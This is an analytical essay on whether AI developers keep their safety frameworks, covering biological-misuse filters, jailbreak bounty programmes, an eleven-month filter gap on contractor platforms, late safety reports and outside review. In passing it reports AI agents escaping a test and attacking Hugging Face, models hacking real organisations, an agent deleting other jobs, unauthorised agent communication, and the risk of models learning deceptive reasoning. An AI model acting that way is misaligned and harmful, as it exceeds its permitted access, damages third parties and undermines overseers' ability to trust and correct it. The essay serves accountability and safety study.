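By 2026 the effect of a framework had become even harder to isolate. California now required large developers to follow their own policies. Voters had turned against AI in the midterm elections, and Democratic leaders had promised to make regulating it a priority, according to CyberScoop. A company that announced a delay in November could expect to benefit politically.

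Investors did not seem to mind either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay. A share price can rise for many reasons, and these shares had been trading for less than two weeks. Still, the rise is some evidence against the view that investors always punish caution. It also makes the delay weaker evidence that the company made a sacrifice than it would have been if the price had fallen.

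The frameworks therefore probably led companies to introduce some protections earlier. The best evidence is from May 2025, when Anthropic paid for filters before it faced pressure from a law, a rival or a public scandal. The frameworks' effect on decisions in 2026 is much less certain. It would be easier to judge if companies published the options they considered before a release and their reasons for rejecting them. Anthropic partly did this when it explained why it had not held Fable back.

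### Do the protections hold?

Even if the frameworks caused companies to add filters, the filters reduce the danger only if people cannot easily get round them. The most serious failure is a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on nearly any question within a subject. Someone who finds one can use it for a whole project, which makes it much more useful than a trick that works on a single question.

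Since May 2025, Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, offering up to $45,000 for each new one. More than 100 people take part in an average month, trying to get useful answers to eight harmful biology questions that the filters should block. By February 2026, they and other outside testers had found some jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. It knew of no universal jailbreak that people could find with an ordinary internet search, and most of those that testers had found seemed to make the model's answers worse.

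This is better evidence than a company's assurance that its filters work, because the testers earn money by finding failures, unlike the auditors whom the Gujarat factories chose. But Anthropic wrote the questions, marks the answers with an automated system and requires the testers to sign a confidentiality agreement. Someone who found an especially effective technique might also prefer to keep it or sell it privately. Anthropic pays contractors to search for such sales, and they had found none, though it admits that they may have lacked access to the places where sales happen.

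Anthropic also admitted that fixing the jailbreaks had taken longer than it had hoped. It had predicted that highly effective, publicly known ones would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. How reassuring this is depends on how long an attacker needs help. Suppose a novice needs to consult the model on 30 separate days:

One day in five: 30 × 5 = about 150 days

One day in ten: 30 × 10 = about 300 days

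An attacker who had to wait that long would lose a lot of time and be more likely to get caught. But if one long session were enough to produce a detailed plan, the attacker would only have to wait for the next available day, and the filters would offer far less protection. Anthropic thinks the first case is more realistic because making a biological weapon takes months, but says it cannot be confident.

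Some people can use the models without these filters. One life sciences company may have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users are also exempt. Anthropic also serves a version without the filters to government users with security clearances. Since November 2025, it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees instead of the whole organisation. This limits the number of accounts a thief could use to avoid the filters, but Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions over time. The Next Web also reported that for eleven months the filters did not run on contractors' conversations.

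Anthropic has reduced its monitoring of conversations after they take place. It had planned to analyse them with systems that are slower but more accurate than its real-time filters. By February 2026 it had made this less of a priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. That may be a reasonable use of staff, but it leaves the company more dependent on its real-time filters and on people reporting when those filters fail.

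There is much less public evidence about other developers. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra with full protections were encouraging, but they came from a short evaluation, not a standing competition with large prizes. In 2025 Google DeepMind published almost nothing about how well its filters worked. xAI reported that in its own test, its model answered none of the harmful requests without a jailbreak and 1% with one, but it published no outside results to confirm this.

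Stronger filters can also push misuse to other models. The virus researcher in Anthropic's September report turned to its weaker models and got less capable help, but an attacker who switches to an open-weight model may lose little capability. Steph Guerra, whose team at RAND tested open-weight models, said researchers were working on safeguards that resist tampering, but it was unclear whether they would ever succeed. She added that closed models are not tamper-proof either.

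A filter on a closed model therefore mainly delays an attacker's access to a given level of ability. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, according to WPXI, and some of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. If biological ability spreads at about the same rate, each new model's filters delay attackers by less than a year. That delay is much more useful if governments use it to make DNA harder to obtain and to detect outbreaks sooner, two of the measures Guerra's team recommends, than if they rely on the companies' filters alone.

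## Have companies kept to their own frameworks?

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its biological filters had not run on conversations between its models and about 50,000 contractors. This is the largest known lapse in biological safeguards at any AI company. Most other known lapses are smaller, and many involve safety reports that companies published late or not at all.

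### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic first released a model with these filters in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time allowed weaker protections for trusted users only if other controls gave the same level of assurance. In plans it published in October 2024, Anthropic had described vetting as the "compensating control" in such cases.

The contractors used what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms, where people talk to a model and rate its answers. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking on these platforms. It also turned off the logging, so nobody received an alert when a conversation should have triggered a filter. The gap lasted until April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,660 per person.

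Vetting of contractors did not make up for the missing filters. Anthropic had left it to the outside vendors that supplied the contractors, and later admitted that many vendors screened people too loosely to stop even the less sophisticated attackers covered by CB-1. It acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

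On a plain reading, this broke the rule on trusted users, because the contractors' access had weaker protections and no controls to compensate. But it was an accident, and nobody seems to have decided to give the contractors unfiltered access. The lapse therefore raises more concern about how well Anthropic knew its own systems than about its intentions.

### What the search found

Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its February 2026 Risk Report, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). It then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed during the period, in the transcripts it had kept, for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts:

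| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, explains that the company expects an attacker to need help repeatedly over several weeks.

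The search is reassuring about the 62 transcripts that staff read in full, but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. Red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous help, so an attacker with that job would have looked like a colleague doing their job. The Next Web notes that a red-teaming role would have been enough to give an attacker access. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of missing them all, and staff would also have had to recognise any they read. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the search could not rule it out.

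The length of the conversations is also weak evidence by itself. Someone who has thousands of exchanges with a model can get a lot of help in short sessions, especially if they already know most of what they need.

### The corrected rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it said the rating for that period should have been "low but not negligible". The August report also raised Anthropic's rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". That change got most of the press coverage, but it was about models misbehaving on their own and was unrelated to the contractors.

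The February rating was wrong because Anthropic had overlooked one of the places where people could use its models, though nobody had found a mistake in the biological tests. Anthropic now says the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An estimate of what a model can do and how well its filters work is not much use if the filters are off somewhere nobody has thought to check.

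Anthropic similarly said that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right thing to worry about. If he heard that someone had got past Anthropic's filters, he would think there was a good chance that they had found a route with no filter rather than a jailbreak. Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks can't detect such routes, because the participants only attack filters that are running.

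Another error described in the August report involved the scoring used to train models. Anthropic tries to keep a model's written reasoning out of this scoring, because a model whose reasoning is scored might learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. Some reasoning was included anyway, and the company several times believed it had removed almost all such leaks, only to find more. It estimates that they affected 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

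### The contractors who obtained a key

Anthropic learned of a second problem on the same platforms in April 2026, from a tip outside the company. Some people working for its data-labelling suppliers had used a security hole to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and had then used models for things other than their assigned tasks. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters.

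Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. It said nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. It reviewed the logs and judged the biological risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors were unlikely to be working on weapons. He worries more that someone may have collected the model's answers to train a rival model.

Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but the access had been open for several weeks by then. In one incident, contractors deliberately evaded a restriction, whereas in the other, the restriction was missing and tens of thousands of people may never have noticed.

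### Anthropic's first-year review

Anthropic had already reported four lapses in its October 2024 review of its policy's first year. It had finished evaluations three days late and run tests without basic elicitation. It had also replaced the tasks specified for testing a model's ability to work autonomously without first changing the policy. In another area, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required.

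The company said all four lapses posed minimal risk. It argued that the new autonomy tasks were better than the old ones and that the policy was unclear about whether the change needed an amendment.

These explanations are believable, and the lapses were minor. Anthropic's remedies are more revealing. It changed or clarified the policy in response to three of the four lapses. For the fourth, the weak elicitation, it mainly promised to change what its staff did, by tracking such gaps systematically. Anthropic said it had learned that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance with them.

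In March 2026, the company published an updated policy on reporting noncompliance, which now lets staff make informal inquiries about possible violations as well as formal reports. This could reveal smaller lapses earlier if employees trust the process.

Anthropic has also kept some inconvenient promises. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required one. The August Risk Report also met Anthropic's promise to publish a new one every three to six months.

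### Late and missing reports

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and five other companies promised the White House to publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public. The reports were supposed to cover tests for dangerous capabilities. xAI was not part of that agreement, but in Seoul it promised to be open about how it managed severe risks.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
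|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 2024 | About 12 weeks |
| OpenAI's deep research | Early February 2025 | Late February 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card | Not applicable |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | August 2025 | About 6 weeks |

The delay for deep research mattered most for biology because its system card contained OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning about help for novices. When the card was published, subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive plan had been using the product for about three weeks. OpenAI said it had completed its safety tests before they got access, so the delay was in informing the public rather than in testing.

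OpenAI told TechCrunch in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model. The distinction is reasonable if the company has already published a report on a stronger model. But the 2023 promise covered "significant" releases, and OpenAI decided for itself which ones qualified.

Google also relied on a definition to justify releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Members of the public could already use the model, so the label made little difference to the risk. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments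 and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

xAI missed a more definite deadline. It published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and said it would release a revised version within three months. That deadline passed in May without any public comment from the company, and the final version came out in August, over three months late. In the meantime xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, which safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised. An adviser to xAI answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. When the card appeared, it said that Grok 4 might have dangerous biological abilities, so customers had been using the model for about six weeks before xAI told them.

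These delays meant that nobody outside the company could question its reasoning when doing so might have changed its decision to release a model. They don't show that any company released a model it should have held back. OpenAI also fell short of a promise to fine-tune its models as part of testing them for biological dangers.

### A disputed release in 2026

A clearer accusation that a company broke its framework concerns cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in that category. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released it without some of the safeguards its framework required. Those safeguards are meant to protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

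That month, Fortune reported that OpenAI had denied the allegation. The company said the safeguards were needed only if a model with High cyber abilities could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do. It also admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule from the start, but readers of the framework could not have known that. The company explained its interpretation only when it had a model to release. It also had no definitive test of whether a model could work independently for long periods, so it relied on indirect evidence. Even if a company has breached its framework, outsiders can't easily establish that when the company interprets an unclear rule in its own favour and uses an uncertain test to decide whether the rule applies.

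The same problem arises in biology. MCNAIR questioned how much Anthropic could conclude about Claude Mythos 5.1 from so few specialists, but did not accuse the company of breaking its policy. A critic making that accusation would have to show that the model could "functionally substitute" for rare experts, and Anthropic has the best evidence on that. This makes a wrong judgement about a threshold much harder for outsiders to catch than a late report.

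### How independent scorecards grade companies

Several organisations score AI companies on safety, but they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' behaviour as well as their policies. In the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, including xAI and Meta, got a D or D−.

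SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores how well a company's written framework would manage risk. In a study published in December 2025, it applied 65 criteria to twelve frameworks, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI's standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have had decades to develop their methods.

The two organisations disagree about some companies. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the institute's index that month placed Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Both could be right, because a company can write a fairly thorough framework but publish little evidence of following it, or do good work that its framework doesn't mention.

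*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring whether companies kept their promises. It scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, but a company that had good security and didn't disclose it would still have scored badly.

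METR's running index records whether each company that signed the Seoul promises has published a framework. Publication is easy to check, but it doesn't distinguish between very different companies. xAI counts as having published a framework, although it missed its own deadline, and so do companies whose frameworks contain no biological threshold.

Companies also publish their own accounts. Anthropic (2026) has a page, last updated in July, on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Such accounts help readers find the relevant policies, but a company has little reason to grade itself harshly in them.

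Anthropic's good grades in 2025 are a reason to be cautious about all of these scores. Its filters were off on the contractor platforms when the institute published its July index, and were still off when it published the December one. The panel could not have marked the company down for this, because Anthropic itself had not discovered the failure.

### Why known lapses can't rank companies

A company that looks for its failures and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither. The number of lapses that outsiders know about depends on how many happened, what share the company found and what share of those it disclosed. Suppose one company has 10 lapses and another has 20:

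Careful company: 10 lapses × 80% found × 75% disclosed = 6 known

Careless company: 20 lapses × 25% found × 20% disclosed = 1 known

Anyone who ranked the two companies by their known lapses would put the careless one first.

Anthropic's long list of failures is poor evidence that it is less reliable than its rivals. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may have had no similar gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have found some and not disclosed them. Mowshowitz found parts of the August report alarming, but it moderately improved his view of Anthropic because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal so many. He added that this holds only if the company did not leave out the worst ones.

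Even a candid company leaves some things out. Before publishing, Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal messages and documents review the misalignment section of its report. The review criticised the company for completely redacting an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but did not restore the incident. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't assess them without knowing what happened.

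The first step, finding a lapse, is not fully reliable either. In another case from the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with sensitive resources, and Anthropic monitored neither the employee's usage nor the agent's helpers. Anthropic found out because one of the helpers deleted a large number of other jobs, and the security blogger points out that this damage, rather than monitoring, revealed the problem.

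One company's disclosure can also lead another to discover problems of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed its own past tests and found 141,006 runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three in which models had hacked real organisations. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would reliably notice misbehaving models, because it found these incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

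Staff also need to escalate the warning signs they notice. In a letter to Anthropic published by his office, Democratic congressman Greg Casar points out that an OpenAI team had seen the agents communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated it. He asks whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a company involved in its tests, had seen similar warning signs before 23 July. Casar says that Anthropic did not answer when he first asked.

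OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack was unusually detailed, and the company gave outside researchers access to information about it. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Newton (2026) points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. His point also applies to Anthropic, because a company that chooses how much to reveal can reveal less after bad headlines.

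Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. This is probably the most useful thing about the August report, because any company that employs outside people to rate its models can now easily check whether its filters run on the raters' conversations.

Companies can be compared more fairly on failures that outsiders can see without the company's help. Release dates and system card dates are public, so the delays in publishing system cards at OpenAI, Google and xAI can reasonably be compared, though they cover only a small part of what the frameworks promise. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) called for developers to publish a system card with each covered model and a risk report at least every six months. These deadlines would make lateness harder to excuse with labels like "experimental". They would not have exposed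 the contractor gap, because the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the filters from recording what they missed.

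## How independent are the outside reviewers?

Outsiders might have noticed that the filters were off on the contractor platforms if they had been able to inspect Anthropic's systems. But they need a company's permission to see anything beyond its public products, so each company decides how closely anyone checks its work. Companies use words like "external" for several different arrangements. The table compares the voluntary ones, and its rows on written cases and procedures describe Anthropic's rules.

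| Outsider | Who chooses? | Who pays? | What may they see? | How long do they have? | May they publish? | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors who build or run tests, such as SecureBio and Deloitte | The developer | Usually the developer | The model, sometimes without filters, or the answers they grade | Days to weeks | Sometimes | No |
| Government institutes, such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute | The developer volunteers its model | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | No |
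| Reviewers of a company's written case, such as METR | Anthropic, with its Trust's approval | Not stated | The whole Risk Report, except where the law or Anthropic's legal rights prevent it | 30 days | Yes, apart from confidential information | No |
| Reviewers of procedure | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated; about one review a year | Not promised | No |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Potentially internal systems and drafts | Potentially months | Depends on the agreement | Only if the company gives them that power |

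Contractors are closer to suppliers than to auditors. For example, SecureBio helped build at least three of the automated tests that Anthropic used to assess Claude Mythos Preview's chemical and biological abilities, including one built with Deloitte and Signature Science, according to *SecureBio*, an entry in the online guide to that model's system card. SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025 (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*), so this kind of work is growing quickly.

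A contractor can still be frank, as SecureBio was when it published a weakness it found in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. But contractors mostly answer the questions a developer asks them. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, for example, Deloitte graded the plans, while Anthropic decided how much uplift would be worrying.

Government institutes don't get their income from developers, and they can employ people with security clearances to examine hazardous details. But they depend on developers for access to models. An institute that embarrasses a company may have to wait longer for that company's next model, at least while giving access is voluntary.

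Procedural reviews are much narrower. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outsider to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, which excludes "substantive outcomes" from the check. The reviewer could therefore confirm that the right people had approved a Risk Report on time without judging whether its conclusions were correct.

### When does Anthropic have to invite a review?

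In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to work towards regular public reviews of its Risk Reports, and describes the practice as an experiment. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted the public version too heavily for readers to judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a report is too heavily redacted.

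"Highly capable" refers to automated AI research, not biology, as it does in Anthropic's commitments about rivals. Suppose a model could not automate AI research, but Anthropic decided that it had reached CB-2 and then blacked out most of the section on novel weapons. The policy would not require Anthropic to show that section to an outside reviewer unless the Trust asked for a review.

The threshold for AI research is also very high. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is:

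3 × 3 = 9 times

Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81 times

Since July, a model has not met the second test if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic said in August that Claude had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic has a reason to treat AI research as special, because a model that greatly sped up that research could bring about every other danger sooner, including biological ones, before anyone had prepared. But a model could become dangerous in biology first, and Anthropic already finds its CB-2 judgements much less clear than it used to.

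The condition about redactions leaves another gap, because a company can withhold evidence from a report without redacting anything. When METR reviewed part of the February Risk Report, it found no redactions that it needed to comment on, but the argument relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had only summarised. Because the condition in version 3.4 is based on redactions, a report that briefly summarises private evidence might not trigger a review, even if readers could check very little of that evidence.

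The Trust can fill both gaps because it can demand a review of any section of any Risk Report. It can also choose whether the review is public or private. It did not request one for the August report. Mowshowitz writes that in the Trust's position he would at least request one next time.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. These rules are sensible, but the condition about income is looser. Anthropic says reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. Read literally, this allows a firm that earns 90% of its income from AI developers.

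Anthropic's reviewers must also know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead. The policy does not require expertise in biology, though it allows Anthropic to split a report between reviewers with different specialities.

The review begins too late to affect most decisions. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and by then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Anthropic then asks the reviewers for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

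### METR's review of the February report

The most detailed public example is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model it had made, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's tests of this ability were mostly saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The key question was whether the model could, within three months and with modest improvements to its supporting software, do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

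The most reassuring answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Staff who put the chance at 1% and staff who put it at 45% would both have chosen it, so even if all 16 had done so, Anthropic could not have concluded that the chance was very low.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five to ask what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic could accurately have reported only that the other 15 put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey, because nobody asks the others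 whether they underestimated the risk.

METR thought the small sample was a weakness too. If 17% of all staff believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them:

0.83¹⁶ = 5%

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the level of danger that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and its most important table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

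METR also found gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had considered only full automation, but AI could speed up research dramatically by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted evidence that models would automate AI research before they automated dangerous work in fields such as biology.

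Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) says in its summary that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Its own tests and the model's record since release persuaded it. People had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible reports that it had automated a whole field of research.

A company doesn't have that second kind of evidence when it decides whether to release a model. The evidence would also be much less useful for biology, because attackers are rare and work in secret, while many people try to automate research and would gladly announce a success. Suppose a model raised the chance of a biological attack from 1% to 3% a year. The chance of seeing no attack in the first four months would be about 99.7% at the lower rate and 99.0% at the higher one, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from four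 months without an attack.

### What did Anthropic do about it?

METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April. One assessed the report as it stood. The other assumed that Anthropic would correct the report to state that one person had not answered the key question, and to describe the software improvements in the survey as "modest". These corrections would remove two of the nine issues METR had listed. The other seven, four of which METR rated significant, concerned the evidence and the reasoning, so Anthropic could not fix them by editing a few sentences.

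METR's review showed that Anthropic had described a result inaccurately, and it gave outsiders a much better idea of how weak the survey was. But it could not supply the missing evidence or reopen the decision to release the model. METR began work on 6 March and finished 52 days later. By then Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model to which the review did not apply.

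Anthropic gave the Trust its powers over future reviews two days after receiving this one, though the timing may be a coincidence. According to Mowshowitz, the August Risk Report included a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model 62.8%. METR had asked for more finely graded evidence than the survey offered. Scores like these can at least show change from one model to the next, though METR's criticism may not be why Anthropic published them.

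Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. Version 3.4 is a step toward this, because it requires reviewers to protect confidential information but otherwise leaves them free to publish their concerns, including about how Anthropic treated them.

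METR has reviewed at least two other written cases from Anthropic. Both concerned sabotage, the risk that a model would deliberately undermine its developer's work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the first, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For the second, on Opus 4.6, METR received an unredacted report in February and a revised version about three weeks later (METR, 2026). It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it called several supporting claims weak and said that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident.

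METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all three times, probably because these models posed little risk of the kinds it examined. The process has therefore not yet been tested in a harder case, where a reviewer thinks a risk is high and the company has a valuable model ready to sell.

### Has anyone reviewed the biological sections?

METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the relevant expertise.

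SecureBio has since written a report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. The critics who assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 from public evidence cite SecureBio's report as a model for outside assessment, in which the assessor sees all the private data behind a judgement and can ask follow-up questions. They wanted this kind of assessment for Mythos 5.1 and other major releases.

Such an assessment would address the main weakness in Anthropic's case on CB-2, which is that it depends on a few specialists' opinions of answers the public cannot see. A reviewer could read those answers and ask other specialists, who don't know the first group's opinions, to judge a sample of them. If the two groups often disagreed, Anthropic would have to explain why its own experts were right.

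SecureBio knows the field well enough to review Anthropic's biological case, but it also built several of the tests that Anthropic relies on. If it reviewed the whole case, it would partly be reviewing its own work. Anthropic could avoid this by having another reviewer assess those tests, as its policy allows, or by having SecureBio assess only the evidence it did not help produce.

Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, but outsiders examined a near-final version of the model for several other risks. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, METR's findings on the AI research risk matched the company's own assessment.

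### A review written by Claude

The Claude model that reviewed the misalignment section of the August report was a copy of Mythos 5. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented the company's knowledge, left things out or redacted too much, and let it search the company's code, messages and documents. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web.

The resulting review described the section as candid and largely faithful to the record, but objected to the fully redacted incident and criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some test material had leaked into the training data. It disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic said the first two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more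 detail given more time, but it published the report without doing so.

Claude had one advantage over METR: it could search far more internal material than a company would normally show an outsider. The search took 24 minutes, and few people could read that much in a month.

The review was still not independent. Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions, chose what it could search and decided whether to publish the result. The reviewer was assessing the safety of Claude models, so any flaw it shared with them could also have affected the review. It disclosed this conflict in its opening lines, but the conflict remained. The review also did not cover the biological sections.

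Anthropic could make this method more useful by letting outsiders run it. A reviewer such as METR could write the questions, put them to another developer's model as well as Claude, and check the answers against the original documents. The reviewer could also insert a few known errors into a copy of the report and count how many each model found. If a model missed half of them, readers would know to give its favourable review little weight.

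### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting third-party evaluators who would work inside the company instead of reading its finished reports. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect two months earlier, contains no rules for such evaluators, so the value of the pledge depends on the terms Anthropic agrees with them.

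Embedded evaluators could deal with several problems in METR's kind of review. They could examine drafts before the chief executive approves them and repeat a test while the model is still in development. They could also ask why a platform has no filter logs, whereas a reviewer who receives only a finished report may never learn that the platform exists.

The closest precedent with public details is a pilot from early 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine private evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and a single public report. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over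 its findings, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcements.

METR also stated publicly that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had not made it leave out anything important. Such a statement is especially useful in biology, where some details have to stay secret, because readers can at least learn whether those details would have changed the conclusion.

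The pilot covered four weeks and did not assess AI help with biological weapons. To improve on it, embedded evaluators would need to stay through several releases and include people who understand biology. They would also need protection from dismissal after an unwelcome finding and freedom to publish without the company's approval. Otherwise, a company could call evaluators independent while treating them much like consultants.

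Evaluators who work inside a company for a long time may also lose some independence. They make friends there, start to share its assumptions and may hope for a job. Fixed terms and a ban on joining the company soon afterwards would help, though both would make evaluators harder to recruit.

Publication can become a problem even when a company has invited the reviewer. After Anthropic's models hacked real organisations during tests, the company agreed to work with METR on an independent review. In a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked whether Anthropic would publish METR's findings in full, and by what date, and whether it would hold back comparable training runs or releases until the review was complete. An agreement that settled both points at the start would have made these questions unnecessary.

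### How could reviewers become more independent?

In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough. In June 2026, it also proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators. This requirement would ensure that someone outside the developer looked at the evidence, but it would not by itself make that person independent.

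Pooling the money for reviews is one way to make reviewers more independent. Each developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and a separate board would hire the reviewers. A reviewer who criticised one company would no longer risk losing that company's fee. A common fund would also suit laboratory trials, because one trial can cover several developers' models, as Active Site's did.

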